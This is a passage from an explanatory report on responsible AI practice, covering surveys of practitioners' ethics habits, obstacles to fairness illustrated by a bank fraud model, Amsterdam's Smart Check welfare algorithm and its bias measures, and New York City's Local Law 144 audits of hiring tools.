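A much larger survey, conducted by Baldwin and colleagues in August and September 2024, had more favourable results. It covered 414 people in 43 countries, of whom 307 had experience developing AI. Among those 307, 88.0% said they were at least "somewhat familiar" with the principle of accountability and responsibility, and 92.3% said the same of privacy.

Managers reported the most familiarity with ethical principles, followed by researchers and ethicists, while security and privacy specialists reported the least. Developers rated their knowledge of fairness slightly higher than testers rated theirs. The overall difference in familiarity between roles was not statistically significant and may be due to chance, although Baldwin and colleagues emphasise these contrasts. Women reported more familiarity than men, and that difference was significant.

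The survey asked each role different questions about its work. The percentages below are shares of those who answered.

| Role | People with AI experience | Consider ethical principles at least occasionally | Examples of what they reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers and data scientists | 142 | 85.4% | 60% evaluate a model's results to reduce bias, and 49% use diverse training data |
| Managers | 62 | 91.5% | 60% say their company provides ethics training, and 52% say it regularly audits its AI systems |
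| Requirements analysts | 39 | 75% | 56% always or often include ethics in requirements documents |
| Researchers and ethicists | 25 | 90% | 64% of researchers use their institution's guidelines |
| Testers and maintenance staff | 20 | 92.3% | 67% test results for vulnerable groups |
| Security and privacy specialists | 13 | 91.7% | 92% say their company uses access controls |

The third column is weak evidence about fairness. Testers and security specialists had some of the highest figures, but Baldwin and colleagues found that both paid less attention than people in other roles to principles besides privacy. A tester who always protects personal data but never compares errors between groups could truthfully say that she considers ethical principles.

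The answers from requirements analysts are particularly useful because analysts write down what a system must do. Of the 34 who answered, eight rarely or never included ethics in their documents. Ten thought ethics requirements hindered a project's results, while twenty thought they improved them.

When asked how they reduce bias, 40% of developers did not select evaluating the model's results, which is one of the simplest checks available. Only 28% used algorithms designed to reduce bias.

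Managers gave no clear answer about who was responsible. Asked who ensured that their company followed ethical principles, with more than one answer allowed, 64% named the development team and 64% named upper management. Only 43% named an ethics committee, and 43% named the legal team. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Three Obstacles Slowing Responsible AI* reports that few companies define who has to build their published principles into daily work.

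### How far to trust the answers

Baldwin and colleagues avoided mentioning ethics when they recruited participants, so their survey is less likely than most to have attracted people with a special interest in ethics. They also removed 24 people whose answers looked AI-generated, but they could not check whether the remaining participants did what they reported doing.

Some written answers suggest that the percentages are too high. Of the developers who answered, 64.5% said their company assessed ethics-related risks, but one described routine security checks and another wrote only "Peer reviews". A tester said the assessment took place at the start and that "now things are streamlined", which sounds like the pattern in Australia. One researcher said of the ethics statements in research papers, "Honestly I lie".

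When 57% of managers rated their company's use of ethical principles as moderately or extremely effective, they were assessing their own work. When Baldwin and colleagues asked people with AI experience to describe risks to fairness and justice in their role, 40.8% of the answers were that there were none. Some of those people may work on harmless systems, but others may not have looked for risks.

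Two-thirds of the participants came from Prolific, the paid research site that also supplied most respondents to the consultation survey. Some roles had very few participants. Only 15 testers answered the question about finding bias, so the 67% who test results for vulnerable groups are ten people.

### One requirement and five obstacles

Even a team that cares about fairness can struggle to achieve it. In *Challenges of responsible AI in practice*, Sadek, Kallina and colleagues (2024) reviewed academic and industry criticism of AI principles and grouped the obstacles into five types: abstract guidance, conflicting values, difficulty measuring success, a fragmented development process, and weak internal advocacy and accountability.

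Suppose a bank is building a model to freeze suspected scam payments, and its managers require it to be "fair to older users".

**Abstract guidance.** The team first has to decide who counts as older and what counts as fair. In a trial, the model freezes 2% of genuine payments by customers over 70 and 1% of those by everyone else. But it also stops 90% of scams against the over-70s and 80% of those against everyone else. Microsoft's principle that "AI systems should treat all people fairly" doesn't settle whether the extra frozen payments matter more than the extra protection from scams. Sadek and colleagues point out that such moral choices fall to engineers, who may have no training or formal procedure for making them.

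**Conflicting values.** If the team makes the model less likely to flag older customers' payments, the bank will freeze fewer genuine payments but let more scams through. A bank that has to refund scam victims also saves money by freezing too many payments, while a mistake can leave a pensioner unable to pay her plumber.

Sadek and colleagues argue that companies tend to interpret principles in whatever way conflicts least with their business. They give the example of Meta, which promised users "Transparency & Control". It provided a button that showed why a post had appeared, but no explicit way to avoid topics that users found both engaging and harmful.

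Fairness is hard to measure. A bank that uses a model to freeze suspicious payments learns that it has frozen a genuine one only if the customer gets in touch. If an 82-year-old gives up on the telephone menu, the bank doesn't record the mistake, so the model may look fairer than it is. Accuracy and speed of delivery are much easier to measure, and Sadek and colleagues warn that targets for them can work against ethical ones. For example, a team with a launch deadline has a reason not to spend weeks telephoning customers to find these mistakes.

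AI development can be split among groups that each control only part of the process. For a bank's scam-detection model, contractors might label old payments as scams or genuine, a supplier train the model, the bank's engineers set how readily it flags payments, and another department run the helpline. If the contractors were too quick to label older people's unusual payments as scams, the model will be too quick to flag them as well. The bank may be unable to ask the contractors about it, because data labelling is often freelance work with little documentation. The helpline staff hear the complaints but can't change the model.

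**Weak internal advocacy and accountability.** A week before launch, a tester notices the gap in wrongly frozen payments. She can report it, but the requirement has no effect unless someone is willing and able to delay the launch. Sadek and colleagues cite research by Rakova and colleagues, who found that companies worked on responsible AI mainly because of regulation or fear of scandal. If the bank expects neither, it will probably launch on time.

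The bank could improve the requirement by stating that the model must wrongly freeze no more than 1.2% of genuine payments by customers over 70 while still stopping at least 85% of scams against them. Staff would telephone a random sample of customers each month to find unreported mistakes. The supplier would have to share its test results broken down by age, and the head of payments could not release a version that failed.

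Sadek and colleagues would also want the bank to ask older customers what fairness means to them. These customers might prefer a short delay and a phone call rather than a frozen payment, which would ease the conflict between the two measures.

Sadek and colleagues compiled their list of obstacles by searching the literature for problems. They found 466 results, extracted 13 limitations, and dropped those that were unclear or that fewer than ten sources mentioned. The remaining five are therefore common complaints in the literature, but they may not be the most common reasons for failure inside companies.

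Lack of authority is probably the most serious of the five obstacles, because a team that cannot delay a launch can do nothing when the model fails, even if the team has an excellent measure. A manager who can delay the launch can demand the supplier's data and choose a measure, even an imperfect one.

### Checklists, ethics staff and suppliers

Earlier studies of company teams reached similar conclusions. In 2020, Michael Madaio and colleagues at Microsoft Research worked with practitioners to design a checklist for AI fairness. They found that a checklist can turn informal efforts into a regular process and help individuals speak up, according to *Responsible AI Practices* (Ruster, 2025), a review of the barriers to responsible AI. But it works best when it fits the way a team already works and the organisation's culture supports it. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*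 notes that the checklist's designers also recognised that a procedure can't resolve conflicts between values by itself.

People who work on ethics inside companies often lack support. In interviews Rakova and colleagues published in 2021, much of this work was voluntary or unrecognised and depended on what individuals could manage on their own. Ethics review boards and clear ways to raise concerns with senior staff helped. Sadek and colleagues add that ethics teams at large technology companies usually work outside the development process and can't challenge products that bring in a lot of money.

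Widder and colleagues found in 2023 that software engineers could identify a wide range of ethical concerns without a checklist but lacked the power to resolve them. Ruster recounts that some kept quiet because they couldn't afford to lose their jobs, feared being blacklisted or needed an employer to stay in the country. Some found it hard to object even in friendly workplaces. Training these engineers to spot more problems would not have removed those pressures.

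Responsibility can also go unclaimed when several companies contribute to an AI system. Another 2023 study, by Widder and Nafus, found that developers who built one part of a system readily acknowledged possible harms but thought that dealing with them was someone else's job. One manager in Baldwin and colleagues' survey similarly wrote that "we cannot control the end usage".

Widder and Nafus suggest that developers pass on what they know about a component's flaws and limits, and that buyers require this information in their contracts. A bank could then compare several suppliers' results for older customers before choosing one.

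### Which supports help

There is more recent evidence about what practitioners want than about what works. In Baldwin and colleagues' survey, 60% of developers wanted ethical guidelines and examples of good practice, 55% wanted to work with ethicists and lawyers, and 39% wanted continuing education. Guidelines can be popular without being effective, and reminding developers of a professional code made no observable difference in McNamara's experiment.

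Managers who said they were more familiar with ethical principles also rated their company's use of them as more effective, but this link was not significant after correction for the number of tests. Both measures were the managers' own opinions, so even a strong link would not have shown whether the companies used the principles effectively.

Tests of practical tools have similar limits. In a 2026 test, designers using cards about values and harms revised their product ideas, but they worked in short sessions with no manager to overrule them. Ruster quotes a 2021 assessment by Morley and colleagues, which found little evidence that such tools made AI systems easier to govern. Ruster's explanation is that most technical tools adjust a model or a procedure, while many of the barriers lie in a company's incentives, structure and aims. For similar reasons, Wong, who described Francine's letter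 of objection, proposes redesigning company processes, such as the reviews that products already go through for privacy and security. This proposal is plausible, but it is based on argument rather than a trial.

Practitioners seem to pay particular attention to privacy. It came up in 17 of the Australian interviews, compared with 10 for fairness, and participants in Baldwin and colleagues' survey considered it in their work more often than any other principle. Sadek and colleagues cite a global survey in which practitioners prioritised privacy and cybersecurity in all twelve of the very different uses of AI it covered.

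Privacy also changed what the Australian teams did. One participant chose data that raised no privacy concerns because sensitive data was so difficult to work with. Another said that restrictions on access to data sometimes determined whether a project went ahead. When one team discovered that a client might be mishandling personal information, it alerted the client after contacting the agency's privacy officer, a role that often has no equivalent for concerns about fairness.

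Laws, specialist staff and routine assessments probably explain much of why development teams put privacy into practice more than fairness. But privacy is also easier to turn into a task. An engineer can encrypt a file without agreeing on what privacy means, whereas a team can't test for fairness until it has chosen a measure. The same legal and organisational support might therefore achieve less for fairness.

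Many practitioners would welcome more regulation. Several of the nine interviewed by Malone-Gawu wanted common standards like those in the EU's AI Act, partly because they were tired of justifying fairness to colleagues concerned with deadlines and budgets. In Baldwin and colleagues' survey, 66.5% expected regulation to have at least a somewhat positive effect on technology in their field, although a quarter said that AI governance initiatives negatively affected their own work.

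Sadek and colleagues warn that teams under legal pressure may aim only for approval. If the law required a bank to report how many payments it wrongly froze in each age group, the bank might correct a disparity affecting customers over 70 but never check whether its model also freezes too many payments by disabled customers.

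## Fairness: Amsterdam's welfare fraud model

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, an algorithm to help decide which welfare applications to investigate for errors and fraud. The team knew that the city would cancel the project if they couldn't correct the model's bias. By contrast, many of the development teams in Finland and Australia had no fairness requirement that their systems could fail to meet.

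The fullest accounts come from a joint investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) covers the project's history, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* covers the statistics.

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read every new welfare application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant to city hall and visit the applicant's home unannounced. An investigation may also delay the applicant's payments. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

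The city wanted Smart Check to eventually take over the first screening from caseworkers. It hoped the model would outperform them, avoid bias against vulnerable groups, and allow the city to investigate fewer people while rejecting a higher share of those it investigated. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year. It also expected to spare up to 125 residents from debt collection, because people who receive benefits by mistake may have to pay them back.

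Amsterdam had good reasons to worry about bias. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and over six years officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam itself had once used a "Fraud Scorecard" that treated education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

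Other public bodies had used similar systems without testing them for bias. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, Rotterdam's algorithm ranked welfare recipients partly on their clothing and fluency in Dutch, and targeted single mothers with migrant backgrounds. Rotterdam told the journalists that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

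### The model and its training data

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that calculates a separate contribution from each piece of information and adds them up, so staff can see what raised or lowered a score. It used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features such as postcodes that might stand in for ethnicity. The model labelled applications scoring above 0.56 "investigation-worthy".

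The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The model therefore learned to predict which applications city staff would consider worth investigating, a label the city admitted was open to interpretation. This label was a stand-in for what the city wanted to know, as the cost of care was in the hospital algorithm.

If caseworkers had judged one ethnic group more harshly, the model could have learned to do the same. *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (Weerts, 2026), a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, describes such a pattern at the Dutch student finance agency. Its staff had selected students with a non-European migration background for home visits six times as often as students of Dutch or European origin.

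The training data also overrepresented problem cases. City staff had labelled more than half of the records as worth investigating, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries.

### Who had a say

The city consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all approved Smart Check. The Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups that advised the city on welfare, did not approve it. Officials first presented Smart Check to the council in autumn 2021, and one member, Anke van der Vliet, recalled that members wanted to know "is it to my advantage or disadvantage?"

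The council was still not persuaded after two more meetings. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It argued that running everyone's data through an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The council also considered it discriminatory to treat age as a risk factor, and objected that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without democratic control, according to the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam.

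In response to these objections, the developers removed age and other variables that could introduce bias, and used fewer variables overall. But the city continued the project, so the council could influence what went into the model but not whether the city built it. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have supported Smart Check, and thought the council was too afraid of another scandal.

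Elected politicians had little say either. The city council learned of the project only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to begin the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green Party councillor, said the council was clearly "being informed" and not asked to vote.

### Four measures of the first model

In May 2022 the city's analysts tested the model on applications from 26 April 2021 to 28 March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged to find out how many warranted investigation, and their findings had no consequences for the applicants.

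Smart Check wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), published by the City of Amsterdam in the same month, warns that using sensitive information such as age or gender often makes models biased. Smart Check used neither, so its bias must have come from the remaining features, the labels or both.

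The 30% figure depends on how the city defined fairness. Lighthouse Reports published four fairness measures for the first model. One counts everyone the model flagged, while the other three count only the people it wrongly flagged, each as a share of a different total.

| Measure | Calculation within each group | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | Flagged ÷ all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
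| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged ÷ all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ applicants who did not warrant investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |

For every 1,000 Dutch applicants, the model flags about 346, 137 of them wrongly. For every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, it flags about 530, 177 of them wrongly. Non-Dutch applicants are therefore more likely to be flagged, and more likely to be flagged wrongly. But the model is wrong about 40% of the Dutch applicants it flags and only 33% of the non-Dutch applicants it flags. Someone who looked only at this measure, the false discovery rate, would conclude that the model was biased against Dutch people.

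The first three measures are linked by simple multiplication:

false positive share = share flagged × false discovery rate

For non-Dutch applicants, 53.04% × 33.33% = 17.68%. For Dutch applicants, 34.58% × 39.60% = 13.69%, which differs from the published 13.70% only because of rounding.

The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted every group to bear the same burden of unnecessary investigations, which can be stressful and even traumatising. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought that measure focused too narrowly on the efficiency of the model's predictions.

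An extreme case shows why. Suppose a model flags 10 of 1,000 Dutch applicants and 500 of 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, and is wrong about 40% of the people it flags in each group. The false discovery rates are equal, but the city would needlessly investigate 4 Dutch people and 200 non-Dutch people.

The false positive share is also practical to measure, because staff only need to find out which of the people the model flagged warranted investigation. To calculate the false positive rate, they also need to know how many of the others did not warrant investigation.

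However, equal false positive shares can still be unfair to honest applicants. The proportion of a group whose applications really do warrant investigation is its base rate, and it connects two of the measures:

false positive rate = false positive share ÷ (1 − base rate)

The published figures imply that about 47% of Dutch applicants and 60% of non-Dutch applicants warranted investigation. If the developers had reduced the share of all non-Dutch applicants wrongly flagged to 13.70%, the same as for the Dutch, the model would still have flagged 34% of the non-Dutch applicants who did not warrant investigation, compared with 26% of the Dutch. Such applicants make up a smaller proportion of the non-Dutch group, so the same rate of wrong flags across the whole group puts each of them at greater risk.

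These base rates are surprisingly high, given that caseworkers flagged about 7% of beneficiaries. The test data may have contained an unusually large share of suspicious cases, as the training data did. The base rates also reflect human judgements about who warranted investigation, so they don't show that foreigners in Amsterdam make more errors.

None of the four measures can show whether a difference between groups is unlawful. Weerts explains that Dutch law allows a neutral-looking practice that particularly disadvantages a protected group if the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. If non-Dutch applicants submitted incomplete forms more often, a court would still have to decide whether that justified sending investigators to more of their homes.

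### Why the measures cannot all be equal

The formula for the false positive rate leads to a version of what researchers call the impossibility result. Suppose two groups have the same nonzero false positive share but different base rates. The formula divides that share by a different number for each group, so their false positive rates differ. This means that if base rates differ and the model wrongly flags anyone, the four measures cannot all be equal across the groups.

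The impossibility result rules out equality on every measure at once, but a model that is far from equality can still improve on several measures together. The result therefore doesn't imply Lighthouse Reports' stronger claim that reducing bias on one definition of fairness "will always result in increased bias" on another.

The first Smart Check model is a counterexample. Suppose the city had removed the flags from about a third of the flagged non-Dutch applicants, chosen at random, so that it flagged 34.58% of both groups.

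| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch, first model | Non-Dutch, after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% | 11.5% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% | 28.6% |

The gap between the groups shrinks on three measures and stays the same on the false discovery rate, so no measure gets worse.

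This would still have been a bad policy. Out of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, the city would have found about 230 applications that warranted investigation instead of 354. It would also have treated people differently because of their nationality, which Dutch equal treatment law allows only in a few exceptional cases. In this example, narrowing the gaps makes the model less effective but does not increase unfairness on another measure. Developers may be able to avoid that loss with better labels or more informative features, because when a model makes fewer mistakes, fewer can fall unequally on different groups.

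### Reweighting the training data

The developers tried to correct the bias by reweighting the training data. Training adjusts a model to make fewer errors on past cases, which normally all count equally. Reweighting makes some count more than others.

Among applications that had warranted investigation, the city gave more weight to those from Western nationals and less to those from non-Western nationals. It did the reverse for applications that had not warranted investigation. The table uses invented numbers to show how this can work.

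| Past cases | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, warranted investigation | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, did not | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, warranted investigation | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, did not | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

Before reweighting, 60% of the non-Western cases and 40% of the Western cases warranted investigation, so a feature that was merely more common among non-Western applicants would have helped the model predict the label. After reweighting, the share is 50% in both groups, and such a feature no longer helps, although a feature that predicts errors within each group still does.

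On the test data, reweighting made the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants almost equal, as the city wanted, and did the same for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that needed extra scrutiny.

The city had also measured bias among its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before introducing an algorithm. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, a different pattern from the first model's. By comparison, the reweighted model looked considerably fairer. *Researchworthiness*, the city's public notice about Smart Check in the Algorithm Register, stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on "almost all sensitive characteristics".

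But the developers corrected only for nationality. The model still wrongly flagged men more often than women. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting widened that gap.

The gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also grew substantially. This follows from the multiplication formula if the model still flagged a larger share of non-Dutch applicants. For example, the model might flag 35% of Dutch and 45% of non-Dutch applicants, and wrongly flag 14% of all applicants in each group. Then 40% of the flagged Dutch applicants would be flagged wrongly, compared with 31% of the flagged non-Dutch applicants.

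Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned in a letter that a model could be fair to migrants on average and still discriminate against migrant women. Correcting that might leave migrant women in certain postcodes at a disadvantage, and so on. The city gave the journalists separate results for each of eight characteristics, such as gender and Dutch citizenship, so they could not check combinations of them. Such checks also become less reliable as the groups get smaller.

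### The pilot

The city then tried the reweighted model on real applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports, the pilot ran from June to August 2023, though several other sources say it started in April. The city told applicants about the algorithm on the application form and let them opt out, but nobody did. *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG* (Çapkurt, 2025) reports that the model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408.

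Before a flagged application could lead to a home visit, an employee worked through a checklist of six questions, which the city had introduced to stop staff from looking only for evidence that the model was right. If the application still seemed worth investigating, a second employee investigated it, and a third made the final decision about the benefit. However, Çapkurt could not establish from the published documents whether the city told flagged applicants why the model had selected them. Without that information, applicants would have had difficulty challenging the reasons for their selection.

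The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch applicants. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag people with children. The city said it had not looked at parenthood in its own analysis.

It isn't clear why the bias reversed. Reweighting may have overcorrected, or the applicants in the pilot may have differed from those in the earlier test. The 22% gap could also be partly due to chance, because only some of the 408 flags were wrong, and those were split between men and women. Weerts notes that differences between groups are less reliable when the numbers are small.

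Lighthouse Reports found that the pilot mostly increased the number of investigations and barely changed the likelihood of finding applications that warranted one. It suspects that the threshold of 0.56 was too low, because the model was trained on data in which more than half of the cases warranted investigation. The city could easily have raised the threshold, but this might not have removed the new biases.

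The city's own evaluation was more positive about the model's effectiveness. Çapkurt writes that the city concluded the model was better than the manual process at selecting applications worth investigating. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the number of false positives also appeared to fall, but the bias analysis was inconclusive.

Part of the disagreement may come from the lack of a clear comparison between the model and the caseworkers. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare their results on the same applications. But Pulitzer Center says that a human reviewed each application alongside the model. It is therefore uncertain whether the model was more effective than the caseworkers. None of the accounts suggests that the city had shown the model to be free of bias.

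The journalists' analysis also depended on the city's cooperation. European privacy law prevented Amsterdam from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse Reports wrote the tests, and city staff ran them and sent back the totals. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers, which largely matched the city's internal reports.

The city could not recreate its original split between training and test data. Its figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the overall findings were the same. The overall pattern is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

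### The decision to stop

In early November 2023, de Zwart recommended that the city end the project. He argued that it risked automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown that the algorithm was useful enough to justify that risk. De Koning and others on the team wanted about another year to improve it. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, announced that he was stopping the pilot. The city council agreed in April 2024. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

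Some see this as a failure of the whole approach to responsible AI. The city had chosen an explainable model, consulted experts and welfare recipients, tested for bias and tried to remove it, yet the model was still biased in use. This is good evidence that such measures don't guarantee a fair system, and that a developer can't rely on a successful test before release. It is weaker evidence that a fair welfare model is impossible, because the city tried only one correction method, on a model trained on a few thousand subjective labels.

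The same events can also be read as a success, because the city measured bias in real use and an official with authority over the project stopped it. On the five-step test, fairness reached at least step 4, and the checks during the pilot were the kind that step 5 requires. Rotterdam also suspended its algorithm, but only after outside journalists had investigated it.

Accountability also worked in Amsterdam, at least towards elected politicians. Groot Wassink told the council that if the pilot had shown enormous bias, other parties "would have rightly criticized me". This matches Bovens's definition of accountability, since the alderman had to justify his conduct to a forum that could judge him. It is hard to say how much the bias results alone contributed to the decision to end the pilot, because he also faced political pressure and doubts about the model's usefulness. The decision also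 came too late to protect the people the model wrongly flagged during the pilot.

Çapkurt, vice-chair of the Personal Data Commission, which had approved the project, questions the standard that the city applied. Groot Wassink stopped the project because the city could not rule out bias "with certainty", but Çapkurt points out that nobody can. She thinks the city should have decided how much bias was acceptable and how to minimise the undesirable kinds. If the city had set a limit in advance, the developers would have known what result they had to achieve, and officials would have found it harder to change the limit afterwards.

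A fairer model would not have answered the Participation Council's more basic objection. Its members and other welfare advocates wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living and the amount of paperwork recipients have to submit. De Zwart thought it was wrong to judge people by predictions based on past behaviour. He suggested the city could instead use an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. That algorithm would also make mistakes, but a person wrongly selected might only receive an unnecessary letter.

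Weerts is less opposed to such systems. In *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, an interview with her university's news site, Cursor, she says that fraud detection algorithms should be possible in some cases if developers do the work properly. But because of the cost, she doubts that this is always the most efficient approach, and she suggests that governments might do better to prevent fraud.

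Some evidence suggests that officials would misjudge what welfare recipients want if they didn't ask. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain about using AI to decide on benefits. Recipients were more sceptical than other people, who overestimated recipients' trust in AI even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Telling participants that they could appeal to a human increased trust only slightly. The surveys did not cover the Netherlands, but they suggest the Participation Council's distrust was not unusual.

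The case for never starting is weaker because the existing process appears to be unfair. When the city stopped Smart Check, it went back to relying on caseworkers who, according to its own analysis, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, said the choice was "a bit like no decision". Van der Vliet said the council had always considered the existing system discriminatory. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times.

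## Accountability by law: New York City's audits of hiring tools

Amsterdam tested its welfare model for bias voluntarily, but New York City has made such tests compulsory for many employers that use software to choose staff. The City Council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021, and the city began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, a comment on the draft rules by the research institute Data & Society, describes the law as one of the first in the world to require an independent audit of algorithms for bias.

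### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers automated employment decision tools, which are programs that use machine learning, statistics or AI to score, classify, rank or recommend people, and that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. The job must generally be linked to an office in the city. The law covers early screening as well as the final choice, but not searching a database for people to invite to apply, because those people haven't applied yet.

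An employer that uses such a tool has three main duties:

- It must make sure that an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year.
- It must publish a summary of the results on its website, including the number of applicants and the selection rate in each group.
- It must tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess.

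The auditor can't have helped build or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or the tool's vendor. The city doesn't approve auditors or keep a list of them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also leave much of the method to the auditor, including how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

These duties fall on the employer even if another company built the tool. The law therefore names a responsible party, which many ethics guidelines fail to do. But the employer may be unable to change the model, and the seller, which could change it, has no duty to have it audited.

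The notice must explain how a candidate can request an alternative selection process. The law firm DLA Piper's article *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) calls this a right to opt out. That is an overstatement, because the city's rules explicitly do not require employers to provide an alternative. An employer can refuse the request unless another law, such as one on disability, requires an accommodation.

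The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. If the city found out that an employer had used an unaudited tool on 250 working days, the employer could owe up to $374,000.

### Deciding whether the law applies

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, wrote rules that define "substantially assist or replace" narrowly. A tool meets the definition only if an employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

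Suppose an employer bases 40% of its decision on a tool's score, 30% on an interview and 30% on references. The law applies because the score has the most weight. If the employer instead counts the score and the interview for 40% each and references for 20%, the law doesn't apply, even though the score's weight hasn't changed.

Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to their use of a tool. An employer that decides it is exempt doesn't have to register the tool, record its reasons or tell applicants. It could also state in its hiring policy that the tool's score carries less weight than recruiters give it in practice.

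Some claims to be exempt would be hard to believe. The jobs studied in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) attracted an average of 2,404 applications each, too many for recruiters to read. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) reports that companies now receive nearly three times as many applications for entry-level jobs as in 2022, so the pressure has probably grown since. If recruiters open only the applications that a tool recommends, the tool alone has rejected the others, and the law would seem to apply. But to prove this, someone would have to look at how the recruiters work.

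### Calculating the impact ratio

The audit has to calculate an impact ratio for each group:

selection rate = people selected ÷ people who applied

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 40 of 200 women and 90 of 300 men, the selection rates are 0.20 and 0.30. The impact ratio for women is then 0.20 ÷ 0.30, or 0.67. Like the share of applicants flagged in Amsterdam, this ratio doesn't depend on whether the decisions were correct, so the auditor can calculate it without knowing which applicants would have done the job well.

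US employment guidance treats a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, which is known as the four-fifths rule. As Bommasani and colleagues explain, the difference also has to be statistically significant, meaning that chance would rarely produce it. The usual test divides the difference in selection rates by its expected random variation, and looks for a result of at least 1.96. In the example, the tool selected 130 of 500 people overall, or 26%, so the calculation is:

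z = (0.30 − 0.20) ÷ √[0.26 × 0.74 × (1/200 + 1/300)] ≈ 2.5

This gap is statistically significant. If the tool had selected 4 of 20 women and 9 of 30 men, the ratio would still be 0.67, but z would be only about 0.8, so the gap could easily be due to chance. New York's rules require the ratio but not this significance test.

Auditors have to calculate ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of them. An audit in New York therefore has to report Black women separately from White women and Black men, whereas Amsterdam's published results could not show whether its model was unfair to migrant women. In a small group, one person's result can change the ratio a lot. In the department's invented example of an audit, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would raise the ratio to 0.90. An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group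 that makes up less than 2% of the data, as these women do, but must still report the group's selection rate.

For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This comparison can miss disparities at the top of a ranking. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median. The impact ratio for women is 1.00, even if the employer interviews only the top twenty and all twenty are men.

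The required calculations don't cover age or disability, so a tool could reject every blind applicant without affecting any of the ratios. The calculations also leave out people who haven't stated their sex or race, and auditors aren't allowed to guess either. These people can be the majority, since about 60% of applicants in Bommasani and colleagues' data had not reported their race.

### What happens after a low ratio

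Even when an audit finds a low impact ratio, Local Law 144 "does not require any specific actions based on the results", according to the department's published answers to common questions. In another of the department's hypothetical audits, of a "culture fit" score, Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer with that result could publish it and keep using the tool without penalty under this law.

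Separate federal, state and city laws prohibit discrimination in hiring, and rejected applicants can complain to the city's Commission on Human Rights or sue. A low ratio could support their case, but it doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. Bommasani and colleagues add that a 2025 executive order has made it unclear how the federal government will treat discrimination claims based on unequal results.

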